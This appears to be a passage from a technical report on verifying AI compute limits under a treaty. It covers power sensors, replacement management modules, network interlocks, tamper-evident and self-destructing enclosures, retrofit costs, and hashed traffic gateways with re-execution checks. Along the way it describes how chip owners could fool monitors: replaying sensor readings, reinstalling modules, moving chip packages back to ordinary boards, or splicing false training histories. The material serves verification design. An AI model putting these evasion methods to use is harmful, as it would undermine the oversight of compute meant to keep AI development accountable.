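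| System | Chips connected directly | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Atlas 800 | 8 Ascend 910 | 8.0 × 10^21 | 31 years |
| NVIDIA DGX H100 | 8 H100 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 10 years |
| NVIDIA NVL72 | 72 Blackwell | 5.6 × 10^23 | 161 days |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 Ascend 910C | 9.3 × 10^23 | 96 days |

A single CloudMatrix could thus exceed the strictest limit in just over three months without sending any gradients over the ordinary network. In September 2025 Huawei announced a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for late 2026. It would have up to 8,192 chips and perform 8 exaFLOPS (8 × 10^18 operations per second) at 8-bit precision. At 40 percent utilisation it would reach 10^24 operations in under four days.

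CloudMatrix's fast connections run between racks through optical fibres and switches, so inspectors could reach them without opening a server, which isn't possible with a DGX H100. But monitoring them would be hard, because there are thousands of fibres, each chip can send several hundred gigabytes per second, and the protocol is Huawei's own. It would be simpler to treat the whole system as one machine, put interlocks at its edge, and assume that all 384 chips were working on a single job. That would be enough for a limit of 10^26 operations, since a CloudMatrix performs less than one percent of that in 90 days. For a limit of 10^24, a verifier would need evidence from inside the system.

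Ascend servers create another problem for interlocks. Huawei built the RoCE network interface into the Ascend 910, so there is no separate network card to replace for traffic between accelerators. A device would have to go on the cable outside the server instead, which would make it more like the devices that record traffic at the edge of a data centre, such as the one proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).

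### A replacement management module

In many servers the management controller (BMC) is soldered to the motherboard. Others follow the Datacenter Secure Control Module standard (DC-SCM), which puts the BMC on a plug-in board that a technician can swap for a verifier's version without replacing the motherboard. NVIDIA's NVL72 uses the standard's electrical connections, but its module is about 10 percent smaller, so a standard board would not fit. An inventory should record which servers have a removable module and what size it is. For an Ascend server, someone would have to reproduce the functions of Huawei's management controller, the iBMC, probably with Huawei's help.

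The module has access to the BMC's usual readings, such as power use and temperatures, and Petrie and Aarne think it might also be able to read the GPUs' memory over PCIe. Because the module doesn't handle the job's data, a fault in it is less likely to slow down training, and owners may be more willing to accept it than a new network card. But this also means that an inspector can learn little about the job from it. Its readings can show that eight GPUs ran hot for a month, but not what they were computing.

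The module can block more activity than it can observe, because it controls the server's power and could shut the server down when a permission expired. An owner who no longer minded being detected could get around this by reinstalling the original module.

False readings are the main danger while the owner still pretends to comply. Most of the module's information comes from sensors and controllers elsewhere on the board, over slow connections that are easy to intercept. The owner could insert a small circuit that replays old temperature readings. Petrie and Aarne consider the module's readings easier to fake than a network card's, because the job's data doesn't pass through the module. A verifier could compare the module's figures with those of a separate power meter, so that the owner would have to fake both consistently.

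### A power sensor

Of the monitoring devices, a power sensor requires the least knowledge of the server to attach. An electrician can put one on each supply cable or use an outlet strip with built-in meters. Because a DGX H100 can start with only three of its six power supplies, the verifier has to measure all six cables. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues) describes a fast open-source tool for measuring power use, so a verifier could begin with a design that both sides can inspect.

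A sensor on the server's power cables measures the GPUs' consumption together with that of the fans, processors and drives. Eight H100s at 700 watts each use 5.6 of the server's maximum 10.2 kilowatts. A forbidden job on a single GPU would change the total by at most about 7 percent, which ordinary variation in the other parts could hide. A separate sensor for each GPU would avoid this problem. A technician can easily add one to the PCIe version of the H100, which gets most of its power through a cable. In an eight-GPU server, the GPUs draw power from the board beneath them, so separate sensors would require changes to that board.

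Fast power measurements show more than total energy use. Training usually alternates between heavy calculation and the exchange of results, and power use rises and falls with each step. Petrie and Aarne hope that these patterns can help identify the type of job. But power use doesn't reveal which model is training or on what data, and Baker and colleagues stress that no simple formula converts it into a number of operations.

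Petrie and Aarne consider power readings hard to fake without physical changes. The owner would have to run a hidden cable around the sensor or tamper with the sensor itself. A low reading from a sealed sensor is good evidence that no large job ran, because a busy chip can't do its work on an idle chip's power. A high reading has many possible explanations, including an owner making an idle chip waste electricity so that it looks busy. The sensor can't stop a job, but a remotely controlled switch on the same cable could turn off the server until the owner plugged it in elsewhere.

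### What researchers have built and measured

Petrie and Aarne report that a flexHEG prototype already exists and works by measuring power at high resolution from outside the accelerator. They give no figures for how well it recognises jobs or how well it works when an owner tries to fool it. The prototype shows that such a device can be attached, but a verifier can't estimate from their report how often it would be wrong.

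The best-documented device that sits between older accelerators and the rest of a data centre is a "security controller" from researchers at Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zürich. *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* (Dhar, Sridhara et al., ACSAC 2024) describes the controller, which is meant for chips without confidential computing and shares a tamper-detecting container with them. All data between the accelerators and the outside passes through the controller, which encrypts it on the way out and decrypts it on the way in. The controller also keeps a table of which accelerators belong to which job, blocks any exchange between different jobs, and resets the accelerators when a job ends.

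This controller is designed to protect a cloud customer's data from the company that runs the servers. It does not check whether a job is allowed. But a treaty interlock would also need to control which chips may exchange data, and this design does that with a small change to the driver and no new accelerator firmware.

Dhar and colleagues ran part of the controller on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a user can reconfigure. For the part that handles data, they produced a complete layout for a 28-nanometre chip but did not manufacture it. The layout covers 0.46 square millimetres, runs at 870 megahertz and handles about 13 gigabytes per second. They then measured the delay in three kinds of work:

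| Test | Equipment behind the controller | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing files | Simulated solid-state drives | 1.84–1.94% |
| Queries to an in-memory database | An ordinary server | 3.6–4.37% |
| Image recognition with ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 | A developer kit with an Ascend 310 | at most 5.3% |

In the slowest image test, the Ascend chip needed 11.76 milliseconds for its calculations and the controller needed 0.011 milliseconds, about a thousandth as much. Most of the 5.3 percent therefore came from other parts of the test, probably the encryption on the host processor. An earlier design, HETEE, routed all data through its controller, and one image-recognition model took more than twice as long.

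These results are encouraging for jobs that send little data to the chip, but they provide little evidence about training large models. An Ascend 910 running ResNet-34 on single images needs only 134 megabytes of input per second. From such figures, Dhar and colleagues calculate that one controller could serve 90 of these chips, or 2,236 running a slower model, although they did not connect that many. An H100's PCIe connection can carry as much data as ten of these controllers, and its NVLink connection as much as seventy. Accelerators behind the controller also exchange data with each other through its small buffers. Chips training a model together would therefore have to use a much slower connection in place of their fastest one, and the tests did not include such a job.

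*TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer prototype that puts a small control unit beside every processor, accelerator and memory block on a chip. The unit checks each request against a list of permitted memory regions, and once the unit is locked, even the operating system can't change its settings. The prototype ran on an FPGA with eight processor blocks running at 80 to 100 megahertz. The slowdown depended on where the check happened. Access to external memory slowed by less than 1.5 percent, because the unit checks a request while the slow memory is still responding. Access to fast memory on the chip, which responds in a single clock cycle, slowed by up to 20 percent.

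Complete jobs on TeeM3's accelerators took less than 5 percent longer, mostly because of the time needed to set up and finish each job. But the accelerators encrypted and hashed files, and the design is for small computers in robots, cars and medical devices. Its control units are also built into the chip, so they can't be added to an H100. Asmussen and colleagues provide evidence that checks add much more overhead on a fast connection than on a slow one. An interlock on the network can probably keep its overhead low, but this would be much harder for a device that inspected all NVLink or memory traffic.

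### How soon a tested device could be ready

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that developers would probably need less than two years to design and test one version of flexHEG, which could then be added to chips already in use. Those two years have passed, and nobody appears to have published tests of a complete device on H100-class servers. This doesn't refute the estimate, which describes what a serious project could do. Scher and Thiergart also say that most verification methods need years of research first, and they list flexHEG among the methods that need an early start.

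Petrie and Aarne's plan gives an idea of the effort. It costs $10 million to $100 million and combines a network-card interlock, a tamper-evident enclosure and software that checks jobs automatically. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to at least 52 to 92 person-years:

| Part of the work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Study of existing network cards | 2–4 |
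| Open design for the guarantee processor | 10–40 |
| Language and tools for describing a job, with checks that the description is true | about 24 |
| Automatic checks of the treaty's rules | 14 or more |

Forty people could do the work in 1.3 to 2.3 years if they could divide it perfectly, but it would take longer because each part depends on the ones before it. Petrie and Aarne expect deployment within two to four years if the device fits easily into current servers. If it doesn't, deployment would have to wait until accelerator designers build the device into new chips, and existing chips would go without it.

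Two years seems realistic for a simple device, such as a power sensor with a signed log or a network card that enforces a list of permitted partners, because most of the parts exist and the measured overheads are low where traffic is light. Two years seems too short for a device that can examine an unfamiliar training job and reliably decide whether it breaks a rule. A central part of that task is confirming from intercepted data that a cluster ran only the declared code, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. Having outside experts attack the device to test it would take additional time.

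Scher and Thiergart's two-year schedule also leaves out manufacture and installation. The four million H100s and H200s outside China would fill about 500,000 eight-GPU servers. Fitting each server with one power-sensing unit or management module would take about 500,000 devices, and fitting each with ten network cards would take about five million. A project that started in December 2026 and kept to the schedule would have a tested design at the end of 2028, and the servers' owners would still have to install the devices after that.

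## Redesigning boards and enclosing servers: the work and the cost

A technician can plug most monitoring devices into a server within a few hours, but the owner can remove them just as quickly. Keeping a module in place requires either rebuilding the hardware around the chip or locking the chip and module together in an enclosure. Both methods cost more per server and increase the owner's risk of losing working chips.

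### Four depths of change

In an eight-GPU server, each H100 is a removable module. The silicon and its memory share one package, which is soldered to a small circuit board. This board plugs into a large carrier board that supplies power and connects the eight GPUs. A retrofit can stop at any of these layers. The table's lead times for new boards are rough estimates.

| Change | Steps | Lead time | Risk to the chip | Data needed from the maker |
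|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a device to the server | Shut down, plug in, restart, test | Hours per server once the device exists | Very low | Slot sizes and driver interfaces |
| New carrier board | Lift out the eight modules, mount them on the new board, refit the cooling, test | A year or more for the design, then about a day per server | Low, mainly damaged connectors | Pin layout, power-up sequence, NVLink wiring |
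| Move the package to a new small board | Melt the solder, lift the package, clean it, apply new solder, attach it, X-ray the joints, test | A year or more for the design, then weeks per batch | Substantial | All of the above, plus the package's contacts, voltages and heat limits |
| Replace the chip | Swap in a chip with built-in verification | One to four years for the redesign | None to the new chip | The maker does the design itself |

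A new carrier board could give every GPU an independent power sensor. In a standard H100 server, the only power readings for each GPU come from sensors in the owner's hardware. The board could also route each GPU's PCIe connection through an interlock. The board would be even more useful for Ascends, because it could place an interlock on the wires between the chip's built-in network interface and the network port.

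People who work with semiconductor companies estimate that adding a small microcontroller to a board takes a few months, while changing the silicon takes more than two years. The time needed to change a board's memory depends on scarce supplies. These estimates assume that the company making the change already has the board's design files. Outsiders would first have to work out the pin layout of the H100 module, which NVIDIA does not publish, and then build a board that powers eight 700-watt chips and carries NVLink signals without errors. Hobbyists run NVIDIA's older V100 modules on third-party adapter boards, so outsiders can do part of this work, but an adapter for a single chip is much simpler than a board for eight.

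Moving the GPU package to a new board gives designers the most freedom. They could put the module between the GPU and the memory that stores its start-up firmware, and build tamper sensors into the board. But a heating mistake during the move can ruin both the processor and the memory beside it.

### What repair shops in China can do

The best evidence of how practical such work is comes from China, where NVIDIA can't legally repair restricted chips. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that about a dozen small companies repair them instead, mostly H100s and A100s. One repairs up to 500 AI chips a month, has a test room for 256 servers, and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. Another repairs up to 200 a month for about 10 percent of the chip's original price. Their services include finding and fixing faults in circuit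 boards and GPU memory.

Chinese factories have also moved chips to new boards in large numbers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. Workers removed the processor and memory from each card and soldered them to a new board that fits in a server.

So the skills exist, and the price of a repair is a reasonable first guess at the labour cost of moving an H100. Capacity is a bigger problem. If all dozen companies worked as fast as the busiest one, they could handle 6,000 chips a month, and would need 17 months for 100,000 H100s and more than 23 years for the roughly 1.7 million Ascend 910-series chips. A retrofit would also put working chips at risk, whereas repair shops mostly receive chips that are already broken. If the work ruined 2 percent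 of 100,000 H100s, the owner would lose 2,000 chips, worth about $50 million.

A workshop that can move a chip package onto a board with a verification module can also move it back to an ordinary board. At 500 chips a month, one company could move 1,000 H100s back in two months. A new board therefore makes it slower and more expensive to separate a chip from its module, but can't prevent it unless the chip's firmware requires the module or an enclosure ruins the chip before it can be removed.

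### Keeping chip and module together

A secure enclosure surrounds the chip, the module and the wires between them, so nobody can separate them without breaking through the wall. A tamper-evident enclosure shows the damage at the next inspection, while a tamper-responsive one detects the break-in as it happens and disables the chip.

Tamper evidence is easier to add to existing servers because it needs neither a battery nor a way to destroy anything. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from the monitoring of nuclear material, and think a usable design could be ready in one to three years. Attackers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but defeating them unnoticed on many servers is much harder. Inspecting a random sample of 300 servers would probably expose an owner who had secretly opened one in a hundred, provided the damage was visible. For an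 owner with 12,500 servers, one in a hundred would be 125 servers, containing 1,000 chips in total.

A tamper-responsive enclosure usually has a *conductive mesh* in its walls, a thin conductor that winds back and forth so closely that a drill can't pass between the lines. A circuit inside constantly measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance (how much charge it holds). Cutting or bending the mesh changes the reading, and the circuit can respond within milliseconds. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, sudden cooling and disturbances in the supply voltage. A battery keeps the circuit and sensors running when the server has no power. Designers also have to decide what happens when the battery runs low, because an attacker could otherwise wait for the sensors to stop.

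The enclosure can also calculate a secret key from the mesh's electrical properties, which differ slightly from one mesh to the next because of tiny manufacturing differences. This technique is called a physically unclonable function (PUF). Damage to the mesh changes the result, so the original key is lost. This works without a battery, but calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

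*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a response that deletes a key the GPU needs to boot, but an unmodified H100 needs no such key from outside, so this response would not disable it. A pairing update would make the chip depend on the module's private key. If the module then deleted that key, the chip would get no further permissions. Encrypting the chip's firmware with the enclosure's key is a weaker alternative because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, an attacker would need only one leaked copy of the firmware to unlock every device.

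Without a pairing update, the enclosure has to physically damage the chip when its sensors detect tampering. For existing hardware, Petrie and Aarne mainly suggest a circuit with large capacitors, which charge during normal operation and send a destructive voltage into the chip when the sensors are triggered. The circuit goes on the board and needs no change to the silicon. Millions of one-time switches inside the chip would be more thorough, but only the maker can add them, and only to new chips.

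The BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) described tests of ways to destroy an older NVIDIA GPU with a part that costs about $9 and can be added after manufacture. Several tests destroyed the chip, but it survived others. The part would be a small share of the total cost, since a data centre would also need permits, trained staff, safe containment and approval to transport the finished servers.

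Any automatic response will sometimes go off by mistake, such as when someone drops a server or a sensor fails. If this happened to one server in 1,000 each year, the owner of 12,500 servers would lose 12 or 13 a year, along with about 100 working H100s. Deleting a key by mistake would do much less harm because the verifier could issue a new module after an inspection. This is another reason to prefer pairing where the maker will sign the firmware.

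It is uncertain how well such enclosures would resist attack by a state. In April 2025, four devices on the market, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines, had the highest American security rating for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. The four devices protect small processors that give off far less heat than an H100. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the effort needed per device is hard to estimate. That effort matters because an attack that takes an hour per server could be used to free 1,000 chips, but one that takes a month would be too slow.

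Scher and Thiergart think chips that destroy themselves when tampered with are moderately feasible within one to five years, and that technicians could add some versions of this mechanism to existing chips. At least one company, TamperSec, is working on enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post, jonathan h writes that the company's product protects AI chips even against nanometre-scale changes.

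### Cooling and the size of the enclosure

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which has to leave through the enclosure. For a DGX H100 at its maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, the fans have to move more than half a cubic metre of air per second if the air warms by 15 degrees Celsius. Someone tampering with the server could insert tools through the openings needed for this airflow. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but blocks any straight path inside, and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. The foam would also slow the air, so the fans would need more power or the chips would have to run more slowly.

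Liquid cooling is easier to combine with an enclosure than air cooling. Pipes can pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside can transfer its heat to a second loop outside, so that no liquid crosses the boundary. But most H100 servers are air-cooled, and converting them would add to the cost. An enclosure around the chip alone could fit between the chip and its cooler, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well.

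An enclosure around a single chip leaves less surface to attack, and breaking into it frees only that chip, but designers have to fit it closely to one chip model. A box around a server or rack can follow standard dimensions and hold different chips, so it would probably be ready sooner. For an H100, enclosing the whole server also keeps the NVLink connections and host processors inside the boundary, along with the module. A single-chip enclosure would leave those connections exposed, so the chip would have to encrypt the traffic over them.

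### Faults inside a sealed box

Large enclosures are harder to maintain because the more chips an enclosure holds, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. If each chip independently has a probability *p* of failing within a year, the probability of at least one failure in an enclosure of *n* chips that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A common figure for *p* is 6 percent, based on Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* derives it from the 148 interruptions that Meta attributed to faulty GPUs over 54 days, an annual rate of 6.1 percent. Some of those GPUs probably worked again after a restart, so the page's central estimate for failures that require replacement is 4 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* adds 72 interruptions caused by GPU memory and arrives at about 9 percent.

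| Yearly failure rate per chip | Box of 8 has a fault within a year | Rack of 72 has a fault within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 28% | 95% |
| 6% | 39% | 99% |
| 9% | 53% | 99.9% |

The 9 percent is probably too high for this purpose, because most memory errors don't ruin the chip. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* estimates that about 10 percent of H100s have an uncorrectable memory error each year, but in 92 percent of cases the chip switches to spare memory rows and keeps working.

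Newer data from Meta is similar. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, or 0.84 per server per year. GPU memory caused 23 percent of them and faulty GPU computation 7 percent. With a few rarer faults included, GPUs caused about 0.27 interruptions per server per year, or a 23 percent chance of at least one per server in a year. Many interruptions required no repair, and some servers failed repeatedly, with only seven servers accounting for 37 interruptions from numerical errors. On the other hand, a sealed server also contains drives, cables and other parts that fail. Devices on the PCIe bus caused 18 percent of the interruptions, although a firmware bug in the drives caused some of these.

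Other operators report more failures. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If these rates are shares of servers, between 22 and 46 percent would fail within a year. Industry sources told Reuters, in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg, that an NVIDIA GPU generally needs a repair after two to five years. Even at five years, eight GPUs would need an average of 1.6 repairs a year in total. The GPUs in the Reuters story had often run around the clock for years, like many of the chips a retrofit would have to cover.

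One remedy is to seal in more chips than the owner needs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error data from Delta, an American research computer, to estimate that large systems need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cope with GPU failures. In a server of eight chips with a 6 percent annual failure rate, keeping one as a spare lowers the chance of having too few working chips within a year from 39 to 8 percent. Over three years the chance is still about 40 percent. The owner also loses an eighth of the server's capacity from the start, and training software would have to work with seven chips per server instead of eight. Spares are slightly more efficient in a rack of 72, where reserving eight chips (11 percent) gives a 97 percent chance of having enough for a year.

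Cui also found that the GPU System Processor (GSP), where pairing code might run, was the most error-prone part of the GPU hardware. Designers would have to ensure that an ordinary GSP fault isn't mistaken for tampering.

The other remedy is to let technicians open the box while an inspector watches, and then reseal it. At an annual failure rate of 6 percent, 100,000 H100s would have 6,000 faults a year, or about 16 a day. Supervised repairs are fairly simple with tamper-evident enclosures, but a tamper-responsive enclosure needs a way for the verifier to switch off its defences, which an attacker would try to abuse.

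### What a retrofit costs per server

The cost of a retrofit per server is

*D*/*N* + *M* + *W* + *r* × *h* + *s* × *r* × *T*

where *D* is the design cost, *N* the number of servers, *M* the price of the devices and enclosure, and *W* the labour, including any chips ruined during the work. The last two terms are downtime and lost performance. *r* is what the server earns per hour, *h* the hours it is out of service, *s* the share of its performance that the retrofit takes away, and *T* the hours of use it has left.

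Petrie and Aarne's design programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. That is $800 to $8,000 per server for 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers, but $20 to $200 per server for four million H100s in 500,000 servers. States would therefore save a lot by sharing one design.

Downtime is cheap by comparison. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers paid $2.74 per H100 per hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the lower price, an eight-H100 server earns about $22 an hour, so a day out of service costs $526 in lost revenue.

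Lost performance costs much more because it continues for as long as the server runs. A server rented out continuously at that price earns about $384,000 in two years, so a device that slows it by 1 percent costs the owner about $3,840. The encryption controller that Huawei's Zurich laboratory tested with ETH Zürich added delays of about 2 to 5 percent. A 5 percent slowdown would cost about $19,200 per server, probably more than the device itself.

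### Budgets and late-2026 prices

Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would tolerate a cost increase of between 1 and 20 percent, depending on regulation and political support. The target in another retrofit proposal is less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. The two are not quite comparable, since Petrie and Aarne's design goal is based on the cost of the whole data centre, including buildings and power supply.

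An often-used price for an H100 is $30,000, or $240,000 for the eight in a server. *The market behind AI hardware*, from the marketplace Stoa, gives 2026 prices of $25,860 for an H100 of the type used in these servers and $9,490 for the older A100, although it describes the prices in its quotation tool as illustrative. The last column of the table shows what would happen if H100s fell to the A100's price.

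| Tolerated cost | Per server at $30,000 a chip | At $25,860 | At $9,490 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,400 | $2,069 | $759 |
| 2% | $4,800 | $4,138 | $1,518 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $10,344 | $3,796 |
| 10% | $24,000 | $20,688 | $7,592 |
| 20% | $48,000 | $41,376 | $15,184 |

The next table applies the formula to three retrofits of 12,500 servers with two years of use left. The rent and the labour for moving packages are market prices, with labour at $2,100 per chip, the middle of the Chinese repair price range. The rest are assumptions: $500 for a power sensor with a sealed recorder, $1,500 for each of ten network cards plus $2,000 for an enclosure, and $8,000 for new boards with modules. The two larger retrofits slow the server by 2 percent. Moving the packages takes two weeks and ruins 2 percent of the chips.

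| Cost per server | Power sensor | Ten network cards in an enclosure | Packages moved to new boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | $800 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Devices and enclosure | $500 | $17,000 | $8,000 |
| Labour and ruined chips | $200 | $1,200 | $20,900 |
| Downtime | $100 | $500 | $7,400 |
| Lost performance | none | $7,700 | $7,700 |
| Total | $1,600 | $34,400 | $52,000 |
| Share of chip value at $30,000 | 0.7% | 14% | 22% |
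| Share at $25,860 | 0.8% | 17% | 25% |
| Share at $9,490, with rents falling equally | 2% | 38% | 52% |

On these assumptions, only the power sensor fits a 1 percent budget. The network cards would need the kind of political support that Petrie and Aarne associate with a 20 percent budget, and moving the packages would cost more than 20 percent. The cost of the network cards falls to about 9 percent if 500,000 servers share the design cost and the cards don't slow the server at all.

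Supervised repairs would add to these costs. If each fault meant waiting an extra day for an inspector and paying $500 for the inspector's time, a sealed server would cost about $500 more per year. If the power sensor's seal also had to come off for every repair, two years of supervised repairs would add more than half to the sensor's cost.

When the chips lose value, every retrofit becomes harder to justify, because downtime and lost performance cost less but the devices, design and most of the labour cost the same. If H100s were priced at $9,490 instead of $25,860, the network cards would cost 15 percent less per server, but more than twice as much as a share of the chips' value.

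So far, however, old chips have not followed this pattern. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reports in November 2026 that H100 rents had risen by nearly 60 percent in a year, even as NVIDIA's share price fell by almost half from its October peak. Some analysts thought tighter credit might explain the higher rents. James's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers in China tripled in price to as much as $82,000 after a crackdown on smuggling. A retrofit budget set at 1 percent of such a server's price would have risen from about $270 to $820, though the work of fitting a module had not changed. A treaty that set a fixed sum per server would avoid these swings. Higher rents also make owners less willing to accept a slowdown, since each percentage point of lost performance costs them more.

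Replacing the chips is the most expensive option. Baker and colleagues estimate that four million H100s would cost $120 billion, which falls to $103 billion at Stoa's price. If one B200 does the work of 2.5 H100s, an owner could get the same computing power from 1.6 million of NVIDIA's B200s, for about $70 billion at $43,860 each. Fitting the four million H100s with network cards and enclosures would cost about $13 billion, and fitting them with power sensors would cost about $0.4 billion. The true difference is smaller because the higher price also buys newer chips with more years of use. But the B200s on sale in 2026 have no built-in treaty verification either, so they would also need retrofitting.

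## Verifying a data centre whose chips are left unmodified

All the retrofits described so far change something in or around each server, so the owner of a large fleet has to repeat the work thousands of times. A verifier can instead leave the servers alone, trust none of the chips in them, and check everything that crosses a guarded boundary around the data centre. This approach needs devices only on the cables that connect the site to the outside world. No chipmaker has to sign new firmware, and chips of many models can share one boundary. But the verifier has to work out from the traffic what the chips did, which requires records that the owner keeps.

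*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Naci Cankaya and colleagues, gives the most detailed design. Its Secure Gateway Device hashes all traffic in both directions. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the original data. The verifier later picks hashes at random for the operator to explain.

### One request through the gateway

Suppose a customer sends a question to a language model. The question arrives encrypted over the internet, and a server at the edge of the data centre decrypts it. The gateway comes after that server, so it receives plain text.

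Each data packet has a header, which holds addresses and sequence numbers, and a payload, which holds the content. Some header fields can take almost any value, so a sender could hide a message in them. A part of the gateway called the *active warden* overwrites these fields with random values and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right customer. It also sends packets out on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries much less information. Another part hashes the payloads and sends the hashes to the verifier over a separate optical fibre.

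The question goes on to a GPU, which generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest case, each token leaves in its own packet with about 200 bytes of standard formatting. One hash can cover many packets, and in an example from Cankaya and colleagues it covers 150. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator stores both questions and both answers, and records which hash covers which tokens.

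Months later, the verifier picks that hash. The operator sends the two questions, the answers, the model and its settings to a sealed facility. Computers there run the model again, rebuild the 150 packets and hash them. If the result matches the hash the verifier already holds, the declared model and questions explain the traffic. If even one character differs, the hashes don't match. The verifier learns the result of the check but never sees the text.

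Storage is relatively inexpensive. Cankaya and colleagues assume a site with 100,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. Such a site would send out 40 gigabytes per second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives for a year's data would cost about €22.5 million at early-2026 prices, or €225 per GPU and €1,800 per eight-GPU server. That is similar to the cost of fitting a power sensor and far below the $34,400 estimated for network cards in an enclosure. The storage figure excludes backup copies, the gateway, the sealed facility and the guards, but compression could reduce it substantially.

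### How each side checks the other's devices

Neither the verifier nor the operator would trust a gateway built by the other, because the operator's might hash false data and the verifier's might leak secrets. A chip that both sides trust would solve the problem, but Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single method can assure a buyer that a highly capable adversary has not made hidden changes to a chip.

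The design therefore has no processor that both sides must trust. Each processor belongs to one side, and the other side receives a copy of its output through a *passive optical splitter*, a component without electronics that divides the light in a fibre between two paths. Both sides can inspect the splitter.

The verifier supplies the processor that calculates the hashes. A splitter gives the operator a copy of the processor's output, and the operator can detect any additional data by calculating the same hashes from the original traffic. The processor might still signal to the verifier through small changes in timing or light, so the operator adds a device that resends the hashes at regular intervals. This device could alter the hashes, so a second splitter sends its output back to the verifier's processor, which compares it with the hashes it calculated.

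Whoever chose the random values in the packet headers could also use them to send messages, so the two sides generate these values together. Each side picks a number and gives the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit. The hashes prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random if at least one side chose randomly. The devices prepare long lists of these values in advance so that packets don't have to wait.

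The operator also has to stop the verifier from guessing what a hash stands for. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could hash every possible token and look for matches to recover the answers. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens.

The two sides can also share control of the sealed facility. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and runs the computers, while the prover controls the space around them, blocks unauthorised communication and searches people as they leave. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build and secure together.

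### Getting the same answer twice

The sealed facility can reproduce a hash only if its computers generate exactly the same tokens as the original run. AI chips don't always do this, because they round numbers, and the rounded result depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds to 1,000 both times. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, and then adds 1,000, it rounds to 1,001. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip model, the software and the number of requests it processes together. A tiny rounding difference can change one token, which may change the rest of the answer.

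The operator can avoid this by recording the conditions of each run, including software versions, how the work was divided among chips, which requests were processed together and the starting values for random choices. Cankaya and colleagues cite evidence that many fast inference systems give identical results under fixed conditions. DeepSeek has released software for a large production model whose results don't depend on how many requests run together, reportedly with little loss of speed.

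The verifier may also distrust the chips that repeat the work, since the prover's country may have made them. It can give these chips the inputs without the claimed answer, so that they can't copy it. The verifier could instead simulate the chips on trusted processors, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this would take about 10,000 times as much computation.

To check training, the verifier repeats the steps between two saved versions of the model. A match is weaker evidence here, because an owner might invent a training history that never happened but still reproduces correctly. For example, the owner could join pieces of several training runs and present them as one. Only the joins would be false, and a random sample would probably miss them. Baker and colleagues therefore want tests that need little compute to be run on every segment, such as a search for sudden jumps in the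 model's weights. They also suggest random starting weights and a random order of training data, which make a false history harder to prepare. But the order of the data can't be fixed in advance when the model generates that data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments.

### How many records to check

The formula for sampling a chip inventory also works for hashed records. If a fraction *p* of them is false and the verifier checks *k*, the chance of finding at least one false record is

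1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 0.1 percent of records are false (*p* = 0.001) and 3,000 are checked (*k* = 3,000), the chance of missing every false record is 0.999^3,000, or about 5 percent, so the checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, so the same number of checks works for a thousand chips or a million.

The formula assumes that the operator can't predict which records the verifier will pick and can't change a record afterwards. The hashes satisfy the second condition. The formula also assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If re-execution caught only half of the false records checked, the verifier would need 6,000 checks.

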